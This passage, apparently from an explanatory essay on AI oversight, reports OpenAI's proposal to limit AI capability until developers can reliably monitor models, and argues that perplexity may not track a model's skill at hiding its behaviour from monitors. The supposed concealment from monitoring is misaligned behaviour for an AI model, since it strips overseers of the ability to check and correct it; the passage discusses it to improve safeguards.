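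Another response is to keep models within the range where the measures work. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the industry limit how far AI can surpass human abilities until developers show that their safeguards are good enough. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Under such a rule, an insufficient measure could remain useful as long as models stayed within its range. But perplexity reflects general ability, and a model's skill at hiding might improve faster than its predictions of text. Developers would have to test that skill separately to know when a measure had stopped working.
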